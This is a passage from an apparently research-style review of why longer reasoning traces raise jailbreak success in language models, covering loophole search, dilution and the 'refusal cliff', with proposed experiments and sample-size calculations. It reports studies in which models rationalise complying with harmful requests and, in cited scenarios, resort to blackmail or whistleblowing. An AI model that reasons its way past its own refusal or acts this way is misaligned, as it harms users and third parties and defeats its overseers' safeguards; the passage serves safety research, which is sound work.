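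Loophole search is consistent with early settling if the rate of finding loopholes is high in the first few sentences and low afterwards. Attack success would then jump once the model produced any reasoning trace and change little as the trace grew. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern on WildJailbreak, but the steady rise they found on StrongReject is closer to what we would expect from a constant rate. A rate that can vary freely with position fits both results, but it makes the explanation much harder to refute.

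### Effort-minimising reasoning patterns

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, offer a related account in which the problem is careless reasoning. They describe three effort-minimising patterns, which appear both in mathematics and in responses to harmful requests:

- In confirmatory reasoning, the model looks for support for its first response without re-examining it.
- In heuristic reliance, it falls back on familiar patterns or biased assumptions.
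- In instruction deviation, it settles for following only part of its instructions.

A benign assumption about the user is a clear case of confirmatory reasoning, because the model accepts it with no evidence.

Turning thinking on increased the rate of harmful answers in all four Qwen3 models that Yan and colleagues tested, by 6 to 8 percentage points in three of them and from 7.6 to 23.1 percent in the 32B model. The excuses for complying that a model produces while reasoning may be only part of the cause. With thinking off, some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses, focused on the empty space where the reasoning trace would have been. Disabling these heads weakened the internal refusal signal more than disabling random ones did. The empty trace may therefore act as a cue to refuse, which is lost when thinking is on.

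Yan and colleagues' best evidence about length comes from training. They had a model edit long worked solutions to school mathematics problems, either adding the effort-minimising patterns or removing them, which produced two sets of similar length. In four standard models, training on solutions with the patterns raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 12.9 points, while training on solutions without them lowered it by 2.9 points. In four models that activate only part of their network for each token, the rate rose by 16.8 points with the patterns and 6.4 points without them. The patterns made harmful answers more common in seven of the eight models, all except the small OLMo2-1B.

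They conclude that the patterns matter more than length alone. That conclusion concerns the length of the mathematical solutions used in training, as they did not vary how long the trained models reasoned about harmful requests. None of the training problems involved a harmful request to excuse, so careless habits learned in mathematics apparently carried over to safety.

The two accounts differ on what longer reasoning should do. If a model searches for excuses, extra sentences give it more chances to find one. If it complies because it avoids effort, extra sentences should help when it uses them to check its assumptions and do harm only when it uses them to confirm its first response. When Yan and colleagues started the trace with a sentence that encouraged one of the patterns, harmful answers were about 10 points more common on average than when the sentence discouraged it. But the discouraging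 sentences told the model to verify its work or question its assumptions, so part of the difference could come from the model being more careful.

Stating a malicious purpose makes it harder for the model to assume a benign one. When Yan and colleagues added sentences such as "I plan to use this information to commit a crime and make a profit", Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 22.9 to 5 percent. Both loophole search and intent inference predict this drop.

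### Removing justifications at constant length

Mao and colleagues came close to removing the justifications. They kept the recognition of harm in the reasoning traces, rewrote the analysis so that it no longer overrode that recognition, and trained Qwen3 models on the result. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 35.2 to 3.2 percent in the 32B model. A second method kept the flawed reasoning, added a self-check after it, and trained the model only on the check and the safe answer. That lowered attack success to 8.8 percent, so removing the justifications was not necessary for a large drop. Both methods also trained the model to give safe answers, which could account for much of the improvement.

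A direct test would leave the model unchanged and edit only its reasoning traces. Researchers would replace every justifying sentence, since one trace can contain several, with a neutral sentence of the same length. They would keep the rest of the trace and regenerate only the final answer. In a control group, they would edit the same number of other sentences. If loophole search explains the length effect, long traces without justifications should produce no more harmful answers than short ones. Dilution predicts that attack success would stay high, because the same amount of text would separate the request from the answer. Early commitment also predicts little change.

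## Drift away from the conditions of safety training

If drift is the cause, a trace could contain only sensible, relevant text and still end in compliance, because its length puts the model outside the conditions in which it learned to refuse. Loophole search, by contrast, requires the model to write an excuse for complying.

Researchers use this idea for three separate claims. Each predicts a different course for the refusal signal, the part of the model's internal state that indicates whether it will refuse:

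- The training-length claim is that refusal becomes unreliable once a trace is longer than those the model wrote during safety training. The signal should hold up to about that length and then deteriorate.
- Under dilution, the signal should weaken gradually as text accumulates after the request, whatever lengths the training covered.
- The switch claim is that the model loses the signal when it stops reasoning and begins to answer. The signal should stay strong throughout the trace and drop at the end.

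The switch claim predicts a length effect only if more of the signal disappears after a longer trace, because short and long traces end with the same switch. The training-length claim doesn't definitely predict more compliance, since a model in unfamiliar conditions might start refusing everything instead.

### The refusal cliff

The main evidence for the switch claim comes from Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to estimate the probability of refusal from a model's internal state h in its last layer,

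P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The examples of refusal came from harmful requests that the model had refused, and the examples of compliance came from ordinary answers to harmless prompts. Yin and colleagues took every training state from the same place, the last of the fixed tokens that close the reasoning trace. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on examples it hadn't seen.

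They then applied the probe to every position in the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the closing tokens, a drop they call the refusal cliff. Before the cliff, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models from the same families. Those models had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose at the end. The cliff was steepest in the deeper layers.

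Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. But the probe may partly detect dangerous subjects, because all the refusals in its training data involved harmful requests and all the compliant answers involved harmless ones. It was also trained only on closing tokens, so its scores elsewhere in the trace are extrapolations. A high score in mid-trace might therefore mean that the model has recognised a dangerous topic, not that it intends to refuse, while the low score at the end correctly predicts that it will comply.

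The cliff depends on the reasoning before it. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and inserted the closing tokens early, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often. This is the kind of length effect that the switch claim requires. The result doesn't show whether the amount of reasoning or its content made the difference, because cutting a trace both shortens it and removes some of its content.

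Yin and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in the model's attention heads. The closing tokens are the same in every trace, so information about the request can only reach them from earlier text through these heads. To test each head, they set the contributions of the other heads in its layer to zero and passed its own contribution to the internal state at the cliff to the probe. A small number of heads strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off about 3 percent of the heads brought attack success below 10 percent. The refusal score more than doubled when they switched off 10 percent of the heads, but they did not measure attack success in that case because removing so many heads can make a model's output collapse.

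This is causal evidence that a few heads work against refusal, but it doesn't tie them closely to the switch from reasoning to answer. The ablation formula scales down a head's output at every position, so the intervention may have changed the reasoning as well as the switch. Yin and colleagues also chose the heads because they lowered the refusal score, so removing them could also make a model refuse harmless requests, but the ablated models were tested only on harmful ones. The study also didn't vary trace length with the heads ablated, which would show whether these heads produce the length effect.

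Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to select training data. From 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest drop between the plateau and the final score. Training on these cut attack success on JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests, from 32.0 to 5.0 percent in DeepSeek's 8B model and from 31.2 to 3.0 percent in the 7B model. Training on the full set reduced it to 2.5 and 1.0 percent. It would support the switch claim if examples with a large cliff were especially useful for training, but they did not compare the 700 with a random selection of the same size. Yong and Bach greatly reduced attack success in a different model by adding only 50 safety examples, so a small set may be enough however researchers choose it.

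Other work also supports the idea that models can recognise harm and then fail to refuse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines harmful responses that two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, gave after writing a reasoning trace. In 67 percent of these responses, the trace mentioned safety or ethical concerns, and more than 90 percent presented the answer as helping the user. The paper interprets this as a failure of decision rather than perception. Loophole search also predicts this pattern, so the finding doesn't favour the switch claim over it.

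### Three signal curves

Two other studies found different patterns. In Ri and colleagues' models, the separation between cases they later refused and cases they later complied with shrank mid-trace and recovered at the end. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the refusal component of Qwen3-14B's internal state weakened gradually as the reasoning trace lengthened.

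| Study | Quantity | Where measured | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Average refusal score | Prompt, trace and closing tokens | Plateau, then sudden drop |
| Ri and colleagues | Separation between later refusals and compliances | Trace only | High, low, then high again |
| Zhao, Fu and colleagues | Strength along the refusal direction | One position, after traces of different lengths | Gradual weakening |

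Differences between the models can't fully explain the disagreement. Ri and colleagues repeated their measurement on five more models and found the same dip and recovery in each. One of the five was DeepSeek's 8B model, which is also one of the models in which Yin and colleagues found a cliff.

The quantities themselves differ. Yin and colleagues plotted the level of a score, averaged over harmful requests. Ri and colleagues plotted a ratio,

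J = |μ_R − μ_C|² / V,

where μ_R and μ_C are the average internal states of traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and V is the variance within the two groups. J is large when the groups are far apart, regardless of whether the average is high or low. An invented example shows how one model could produce both curves. Suppose that it complies with 70 percent of harmful requests and that a probe gives these refusal scores:

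| Position | Later refusals | Later compliances | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

The average score rises and then falls sharply, like the refusal cliff, while the gap between the requests the model answers and the rest shrinks and then recovers, like J. Midway through the trace, the model represents every request as dangerous, including those it later answers. At the end, the score falls only for the requests it answers, so the average drops and the gap widens again.

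The curves also end in different places. Ri and colleagues removed the closing markers before analysing the traces, so their measurements stop roughly where the cliff begins. Like Yin and colleagues, they also rescaled every trace to the same length, so the midpoint is token 150 of a 300-token trace but token 2,000 of a 4,000-token one. Averaging across such traces would hide a threshold at a particular number of tokens, so neither curve can test the training-length claim. A flat plateau within each trace is also compatible with gradual weakening between traces, if longer traces have lower plateaus.

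Results at the start of the trace also depend on what researchers measure. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that at the first generated token, the model's deep layers suppressed words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", even when the model eventually refused. Yet Ri and colleagues found that this is one of the points where later refusals and compliances are easiest to tell apart. Both findings can be true because a model can be about to write "Okay" in every case while other parts of its state already differ between refusals and compliances.

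Even when a probe transfers poorly, the shape of the curve it produces can be useful. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a classifier that tracked how a harmfulness score changed over the prompt and the reasoning tended to do better than the probe alone when the probe generalised badly to new data. The shape of the refusal cliff may therefore be more informative than the height of its plateau.

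Differences in measurement could therefore explain most of the disagreement, although none of these studies calculated all three quantities on the same traces. The recovery of J is also weaker evidence against dilution than it seems. Dilution should be greatest at the end of the trace, but J could still recover there if dilution made the model comply with some requests and not others, because the model's internal state would separate the two groups just before it answered.

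### Safety training at random lengths

The training-length claim is easier to test by changing the training. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a 1.5B model that had already learned from mathematics and science to reason for a requested number of tokens. They trained it for safety on Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain data, adding an instruction to each prompt to think for n tokens, with n chosen at random between 0 and 4,000. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for safe answers, as judged by Llama-Guard, and for keeping to the requested length. They gave an 8B model the same training.

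Balaji and colleagues then tested the models on StrongReject at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Safety improved as the traces grew longer. At 512 tokens, only about 40 percent of responses were safe. They give few other exact figures, but their results for compressed versions of the 1.5B model allow an estimate of the gain from longer reasoning. The 8-bit version at 2,048 tokens was 1.4 percentage points less safe than the full model at 1,024 tokens, and 8-bit versions were generally 3 to 7 points less safe than full ones. The full model therefore gained roughly 2 to 6 points, or one to three of the 60 test prompts, when its reasoning doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens.

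The experiment doesn't test the training-length claim properly, because the claim concerns lengths outside the training range and all four test lengths fall within it. Balaji and colleagues also did not train a second model on short traces only, so even a flat result would not have shown that the variety of lengths was responsible.

The result does count against the stronger claim that unfamiliar length is the only cause of the length effect. If n was equally likely to take any value in the range, the model had as much training near 512 tokens as near 2,048 but was still less safe at 512, so something other than coverage made the longer traces safer. Longer traces may have given the model more room to work out what a request is for. They may also have made it more cautious, which can't be ruled out because Balaji and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

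### Attention to the request

The usual argument for dilution starts from the way attention works. At each step, a model distributes a fixed total of attention over all earlier tokens, so the request has to compete with the reasoning trace. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, develop this argument and report that attention to the input does fall as the trace gets longer. In a simplified version of their formula, a request of n tokens followed by a trace of L tokens receives the share

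nr / (nr + L),

where r is the attention that an average request token gets relative to an average trace token. If r is 1, a 100-token request receives 25 percent of the attention after 300 tokens of reasoning and 2.4 percent after 4,000.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues call this decline a structural inevitability. They add that the usual way of encoding a token's position tends to reduce attention over long distances, which would lower r as the trace grows. But r also depends on what the model has learned to attend to. A model that gave each request token about 13 times as much attention as a trace token would keep the request's share at 25 percent even after 4,000 tokens. The request can also influence the output when it receives little direct attention, because the trace often restates it and the model can attend to the restatement.

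A more direct test is to repeat the request after the trace. Wu, Xiong and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models, using 520 harmful requests, each disguised in three published ways, and limiting reasoning to 4,096 tokens. They compared repeating the full request with adding a short summary of it or a general safety reminder that didn't mention it. The table shows the average percentage of requests each model refused.

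| Text added after the trace | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 53.8 |
| Full request | 61.8 | 58.5 |
| Summary of the request, with an instruction to check its safety | 60.8 | 56.0 |
| General safety reminder | 63.6 | 60.1 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B had refused an average of 74.7 percent of requests. Repeating the request therefore recovered 5 of the 18 points lost to reasoning, just over a quarter. It recovered the whole loss for one disguise, about a fifth for another and almost none for the third. If dilution were the main cause, repeating the request should have recovered most of the loss for each disguise.

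The safety reminder is harder for the dilution explanation to account for, because it raised refusal by more than repeating the request did. Perhaps any late prompt to reconsider makes these models more cautious. Wu, Xiong and colleagues reply that the reminder works only on safety tests. On mathematics and logic problems with distracting text, repeating the problem raised accuracy by about 3 points, while the safety reminder lowered it slightly. These results are reasonable evidence that long reasoning makes models worse at keeping track of their input in general. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because the researchers did not check whether either addition made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

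Disguising the requests may have biased the test against the dilution explanation. Repeating a disguised request also repeats the disguise, which could mislead the model again. Plain requests would avoid this problem, but the same models refused nearly all of them with thinking on or off, so there was no drop in refusals for repetition to reverse.

### Distracting context

If irrelevant text can dilute a request, adding it to the prompt might have a similar effect. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of distractor to questions from 11 existing tests: a random document, a random chat history, or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Average scores for seven models fell by 8 to 81 percent, depending on the model and the distractor.

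Two of the tests used statements about a model's self-awareness and wish to survive, a third measured social bias, and none measured refusal. Lee and colleagues conclude that random text is enough to cause misalignment, but the bias scores they cite for this come from the misleading passages. DeepSeek-R1's score on the bias test fell from 93.0 to 33.7 percent with a misleading passage and only to 87.0 percent with a random document. Other results support their conclusion better, such as the drop in GPT-OSS-120B's score on the survival questions from 84.7 to 49.5 percent with a random document.

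The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning appears to come from the resemblance, not the amount of text. Lee and colleagues describe this as a case in which more reasoning makes performance worse. But they did not set the length of the reasoning, so the selection problem applies here too, and a confusing passage could cause both the long trace and the wrong answer.

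Wu, Xiong and colleagues varied the reasoning limit and compared accuracy on competition mathematics problems with and without an added irrelevant sentence.

| Qwen3-8B | Without distractor | With distractor | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.8% | 18.8% | 10% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens | 24.6% | 20.4% | 17% |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 31.7% | 25.0% | 21% |

They describe the growing loss as a collapse of alignment, even though the distracted model still solved more problems when it could reason for longer. The loss grew because longer reasoning helped less with a distractor present. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy with the distractor also rose with longer reasoning, from 51.7 to 58.3 percent.

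Together, these results favour a version of dilution in which the content of the surrounding text matters. If amount alone were responsible, a random document should do as much damage as a misleading passage of the same length. Lee and colleagues also found that incorrect answers came with more attention to the distractor, which suggests that models sometimes fail because similar text draws their attention away from the question. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B for identifying the useful information in its context as well as for correct answers, its average score with misleading passages rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Training can therefore reduce distraction, at least when the distractor is in the prompt. Text that the model writes itself may be harder to ignore, because it is usually relevant to the request.

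### What would remove the length effect

If the training-length claim is right, safety training across the full range of lengths should remove the length effect. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same requests, one with only short traces and the other with traces of every length, and then have both reason well past the short limit. Compliance with harmful requests should rise with length only in the copy trained on short traces. If dilution is the cause, compliance should rise in both copies, unless training on long traces also taught the model to give the request more attention.

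If dilution causes the length effect, restating the request late in the trace should remove it, even in a model whose safety training included only short traces. The restatement must contain no safety instruction, and it should reduce compliance with harmful requests more than an unrelated passage of the same length does. It should not increase refusals of harmless requests, since that would suggest greater caution rather than a restored memory of the request.

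If models lose the refusal signal when they switch from reasoning to answering, training across trace lengths might still help by giving them practice moving from a long trace to a safe answer. Restating the request would help much less, because the signal would be strong both before and after the restatement and would still drop at the closing tokens.

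## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Restating the request late in the trace tests dilution well, but it can't separate intent inference from loophole search, since both predict that the length effect will stay the same. Most single experiments also fail to separate some of the explanations. The table gives each explanation's prediction for eight interventions.

The length effect is the change in attack success between an empty trace and a full one. Extra computation and intent inference would explain why a model gets safer with a full trace, while loophole search and drift would explain why it gets less safe. Early commitment could explain either change, but only if the change comes from the first sentence or two of the trace. "Kept" means the change remains after the intervention, "removed" means most of it is gone, and "reversed" means attack success moves in the opposite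 direction. When researchers edit a trace, they leave the model's own opening sentence in place.

| Intervention | Extra computation | Intent inference | Loophole search | Drift | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler at matched length | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Unrelated coherent text at matched length | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Intent stated in the prompt | No prediction | Removed | Removed | Kept | No prediction |
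| Justifying sentences regenerated | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Request restated late in the trace | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Safety training across lengths | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Removed | No prediction |
| Trace swap at matched length | Kept | Reversed | Reversed | Kept | Kept |
| Several short samples against one long one, equal total tokens | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed | Kept |

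The drift column gives the predictions of dilution, except in the safety training row, where it gives the prediction of the claim that refusal fails on traces longer than those used in training. Some cells have no prediction because the intervention changes more than the trace. Stating the purpose could change a decision the model makes before it reasons, and it could also make the extra computation unnecessary. Safety training on long traces might teach a model to reject excuses or to commit sooner.

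The best donor for the trace swap is another trace that the same model wrote for the same prompt, with the same opening sentence, about the same length and the opposite outcome. If the reasoning matters, swapping in the donor trace should change the answer to match the donor's outcome. Such pairs should be very rare if the early-commitment explanation is right, so failing to find any would be evidence for it.

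In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a method that could supply more donors. They gave a 14B DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved progressively more of each trace into a prompt with no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. A safety version could generate reasoning under a prompt that states a harmless purpose, discard the traces that mention that purpose, and move the rest to a prompt that states no purpose.

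For the last row, researchers might compare one trace of 800 tokens with eight traces cut off after 100 tokens, each followed by its own answer. This keeps the total computation the same but limits each answer in the short group to 100 tokens of reasoning. Only the early-commitment explanation predicts that the short traces will already show the full effect.

The scoring rule can affect the result of this comparison. If a model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over nine samples refuses it 73 percent of the time, even though the model's reasoning is no better. Averaging the answers avoids this. Counting how often at least one short sample complies also tests the loophole-search explanation. If each sentence has a 2 percent chance of containing an excuse, 18 percent of ten-sentence traces will contain one, but 80 percent of sets of eight such traces will, the same as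 for a single 80-sentence trace. The drift explanation gives no reason to expect this match.

Researchers have made similar comparisons in mathematics and coding. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanations for why independent attempts beat attempts that build on earlier ones. It matched the two methods by number of solutions rather than tokens, and models thought for much less time when they could see an earlier solution. *Does Thinking More always Help?* matched total tokens instead. As the token budget grew, accuracy held steady or improved with independent traces but could fall with a single extended trace.

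### The smallest set that separates all five

Four of the experiments are the fewest that can separate every pair of explanations: unrelated text at matched length, regenerated justifications, the late restatement and several short samples. Only the short samples separate extra computation from early commitment, only regenerated justifications separate intent inference from loophole search, and only the restatement separates extra computation from drift. None of these three separates extra computation from intent inference, so the set also needs filler, unrelated text or a trace swap.

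Replacing a model's reasoning with coherent, unrelated text is a better test than using swaps or filler. Swaps work only on prompts where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, and filler can disrupt the response. *Why2Speak* tested changes to a model's reasoning about whether to intervene or abstain. Keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7 percent of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3 percent. The paper attributes much of the filler's effect to the broken format. Coherent text should be less disruptive, though that needs checking too.

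The four experiments can detect drift only if dilution causes it. If unfamiliar length were the cause, restating the request wouldn't help, and all four results would match those for extra computation except in direction, because drift would normally make the model less safe and extra computation safer. The experiment on safety training across lengths would then be worth running, although it takes much more compute than the other four because it requires training at least two copies of a model.

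Tests with unrelated text and short samples are not enough by themselves, because attack success in a real model is the net result of effects that can oppose each other. A model could get safer overall because its better inference of intent outweighs its tendency to find excuses to comply. Researchers who looked only at the direction of the change would then miss the loophole search.

### Tests that separate little

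Turning thinking off is the most common test and one of the least informative. It removes the computation, the analysis, the excuses, the added text and the opening sentence all at once, so every explanation predicts that the effect will disappear. Effort settings also change these together, and they don't set an exact length.

Correlating natural trace length with refusal is worse, because of the selection problem. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) shows this problem in mathematics. In Qwen3-4B, trace length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252, apparently because the model wrote more on attempts that were going badly. Wang and Reid then sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short traces with traces at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan for the same question. The penalty for length almost vanished, with the longer traces 0.5 percentage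 points less accurate across 13 reasoning models from outside DeepSeek's distilled family.

Among the reasoning models, only DeepSeek's distilled models gained from the longer traces, by 1.9 points. Independent copies built from the same base model, teacher and recipe did not gain. This matters for safety research because much of the evidence on reasoning length and refusal comes from DeepSeek's distilled models, which may use long traces in an unusual way.

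A partial remedy is to measure length relative to other traces for the same prompt. *To Think or Not to Think* did this by subtracting the average length of a question's correct answers and dividing by their standard deviation. But deciding to refuse can still shorten a trace. Wang and Reid's pairing has a related problem when applied to safety. A plan for answering a request already includes the decision to answer it, so matching on the plan would remove most of the effect researchers want to measure. Matching only on the opening sentence would avoid this.

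### A two-by-two design

A factorial experiment can vary both the length and the content of the reasoning trace, so that researchers can see whether the effect of one depends on the other. Every trace starts with the model's own opening sentence. In the relevant condition, the model's own reasoning follows, either in full or cut after the first tenth. In the neutral condition, unrelated prose of the same two lengths follows instead. Researchers match the length of each neutral passage to a particular trace so that they can keep every trace, because a fixed minimum length would exclude short traces and therefore many of the refusals.

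If R is the refusal rate in each condition, the interaction is

I = (R long, relevant − R short, relevant) − (R long, neutral − R short, neutral).

The interaction measures how much more the refusal rate changes when the added length consists of reasoning. The next table uses invented refusal rates to show the pattern under each explanation. Refusal rates are in percent, and interactions are in percentage points.

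| Explanation | Prompts | Neutral, short | Neutral, long | Relevant, short | Relevant, long | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Harmful | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Extra computation | Harmless | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Intent inference | Harmful | 45 | 45 | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| Intent inference | Harmless | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| Loophole search | Harmful | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
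| Loophole search | Harmless | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| Drift | Harmful | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Drift | Harmless | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Early commitment | Harmful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Early commitment | Harmless | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Under intent inference, the interaction on harmful prompts is (55 − 45) − (45 − 45) = 10. It has the opposite sign on harmless prompts, because the model gets better at telling the two apart. Under loophole search, the interaction has the same sign on both, because a model that looks for reasons to comply will also find them for harmless requests that it first mistook for harmful ones.

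The harmless prompts also help distinguish intent inference from general caution. If longer reasoning only made the model more cautious, the interaction would be +10 on both sets, and researchers who tested only harmful prompts would mistake this for intent inference.

Three explanations predict no interaction, but their predictions differ in the neutral columns. Extra computation predicts that longer neutral text raises refusal, drift predicts that it lowers refusal, and early commitment predicts no change. The numbers for extra computation are based on the assumption that it makes the model more cautious. If it instead made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, refusal of harmless prompts would fall, by the same amount with both kinds of text.

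Parts of this design already exist outside safety. Wang and Reid padded concise mathematical reasoning with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Reasoning of roughly similar length beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has three of the four conditions, though for conversations instead of traces. It compares a model's earlier replies with short neutral text and with neutral text as long as the replies. It matches length by counting words, but a test of extra computation should count tokens.

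### Sample size

Estimating an interaction takes a large sample because the estimate combines the errors of four refusal rates. With n independent answers in each condition and a true refusal rate p, the variance of each estimated rate is p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.25/n when p is near 50 percent. The four variances add, so the interaction has a variance of about 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n and a standard error of about 1/√n.

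A two-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power when the true effect is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of 10 points,

0.10 = 2.80/√n, so n = (2.80/0.10)² = 784.

The experiment therefore needs 784 answers in each of four conditions, or 3,136 in total, and another 3,136 for harmless prompts. Comparing only two conditions would take 392 answers in each to detect a difference of the same size. Yang and colleagues' trace-swap study used 100 prompts per condition. With that number, researchers could reliably detect only an interaction of 28 points or more.

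Few sets of prompts give rates near 50 percent, but Phi-4-Reasoning comes close on two, so it would suit this experiment. Ri and colleagues report that it complied with 47.6 percent of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and refused 45.8 percent of 1,319 harmless prompts from OR-Bench. On AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, it complied with only 3.7 percent, which leaves little room for safety to improve. An average near 50 percent isn't enough if there are few prompts that the model sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses. Researchers can find these prompts by sampling several answers to each one, but they then need fresh answers for the experiment, since some prompts will have drawn mixed answers only by chance.

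Repeated prompts change the calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, with several answers per question. Extended to four conditions, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 4σ²/K)/δ².

Here n is the number of prompts, K the number of answers per prompt in each condition, and δ the interaction to detect. σ² is the average variance among answers to the same prompt, and ω² is the variance of the true interaction across prompts. If refusal rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, as in one of Miller's examples, σ² is 1/6. The next table also assumes that the true interaction has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts.

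| Answers per prompt in each condition | Prompts needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 554 | 2,216 |
| 2 | 293 | 2,344 |
| 5 | 136 | 2,720 |
| 10 | 84 | 3,360 |

Even with one answer per condition, the experiment needs fewer than 784 prompts, because every prompt appears in all four conditions and differences in difficulty cancel out. Repeats reduce the number of prompts needed but increase the total number of answers, and they can't remove the variation between prompts. If that variation had a standard deviation of 40 points, the experiment would need at least about 126 prompts, however many repeats it used.

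Treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent is a serious mistake because it overstates the experiment's precision. If each condition used its own 78 prompts, with ten answers to each, and refusal rates had the same even spread, the 780 answers would give only as much information as about 195 independent ones. The smallest detectable interaction would double to 20 points. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. In a refusal experiment, each repeat should also use a new trace wherever possible, because answers that follow the same trace mostly agree.

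The normal approximation behind these formulas is doubtful with only 84 prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points. One alternative is a permutation test, in which researchers calculate the interaction for each prompt, flip the signs at random many times, and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software for paired tests of this kind and for correcting for multiple comparisons.

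A study that covers several models needs more answers per condition to correct for multiple comparisons. For example, testing four models on both harmful and harmless prompts gives eight interactions. Dividing the 5 percent false-positive rate among them raises the requirement from 784 to about 1,280 independent answers per condition.

### Text the model would not have written

The main threat to all these experiments is that inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write at that point. The text might then have no effect, or its oddness might change the model's behaviour. Wang and Reid checked 335 longer rewrites of reasoning with a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed token according to the model's own probabilities. It rejected the first token of every rewrite, even those the same model had written under a different prompt.

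Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning of four models, in scenarios where the models sometimes resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The effects on the models' decisions were close to zero when the sentences were handwritten, came from other models or came from the same model's other traces. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead sampled continuations from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. With some kinds of sentence, blackmail or whistleblowing disappeared completely.

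A safety researcher who inserts an excuse they wrote into a model's reasoning and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the model had committed to its answer early. The best control is text sampled from the same model at the same point. This works well for excuses, objections and restatements, which a model might write by itself.

It can't fully solve the problem for neutral text, because a model is unlikely to write an encyclopedia article while reasoning about a request. But both neutral conditions contain strange text, so in the factorial design any effect of strangeness that doesn't depend on length cancels out of the interaction. An effect that grows with length would not cancel, but researchers could look for one by using several kinds of neutral text, as *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) does with worked problems, problems without solutions, and news and encyclopedia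 prose. The equivalent for refusal would be reasoning about another harmful request, reasoning about a harmless one, and ordinary prose.

Editing a trace can also have an effect regardless of what the new text contains. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) compares traces that contain an inserted hint with untouched traces. This keeps the query fixed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the hint's content from the effect of inserting text at all. Researchers can separate them with a sham edit, in which they stop the trace at the same point, let the model write its next sentence freely, and then continue exactly as in the real edit. They can also cut out a sentence and paste the same sentence back. If that changes the refusal rate, the software has a fault.

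The sham edit should come at a similar point in the trace to the real edit. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures the effect of cutting traces at steps where the model seemed to skip part of its working. The estimated effect was 0.161 compared with cuts at random places, but only 0.046 compared with cuts two steps away. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from where in the trace those steps tended to occur.

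Even after a justification is replaced, the model can write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stopped returning, which took about one to four rounds for sentences about self-preservation. In a refusal experiment, however, keeping only the traces in which no justification returns would favour traces that were already likely to end in refusal. It is safer to edit a finished trace and regenerate only the answer. The replacements also have to differ in meaning from the original, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) warns that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such samples.

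### Mixed mechanisms

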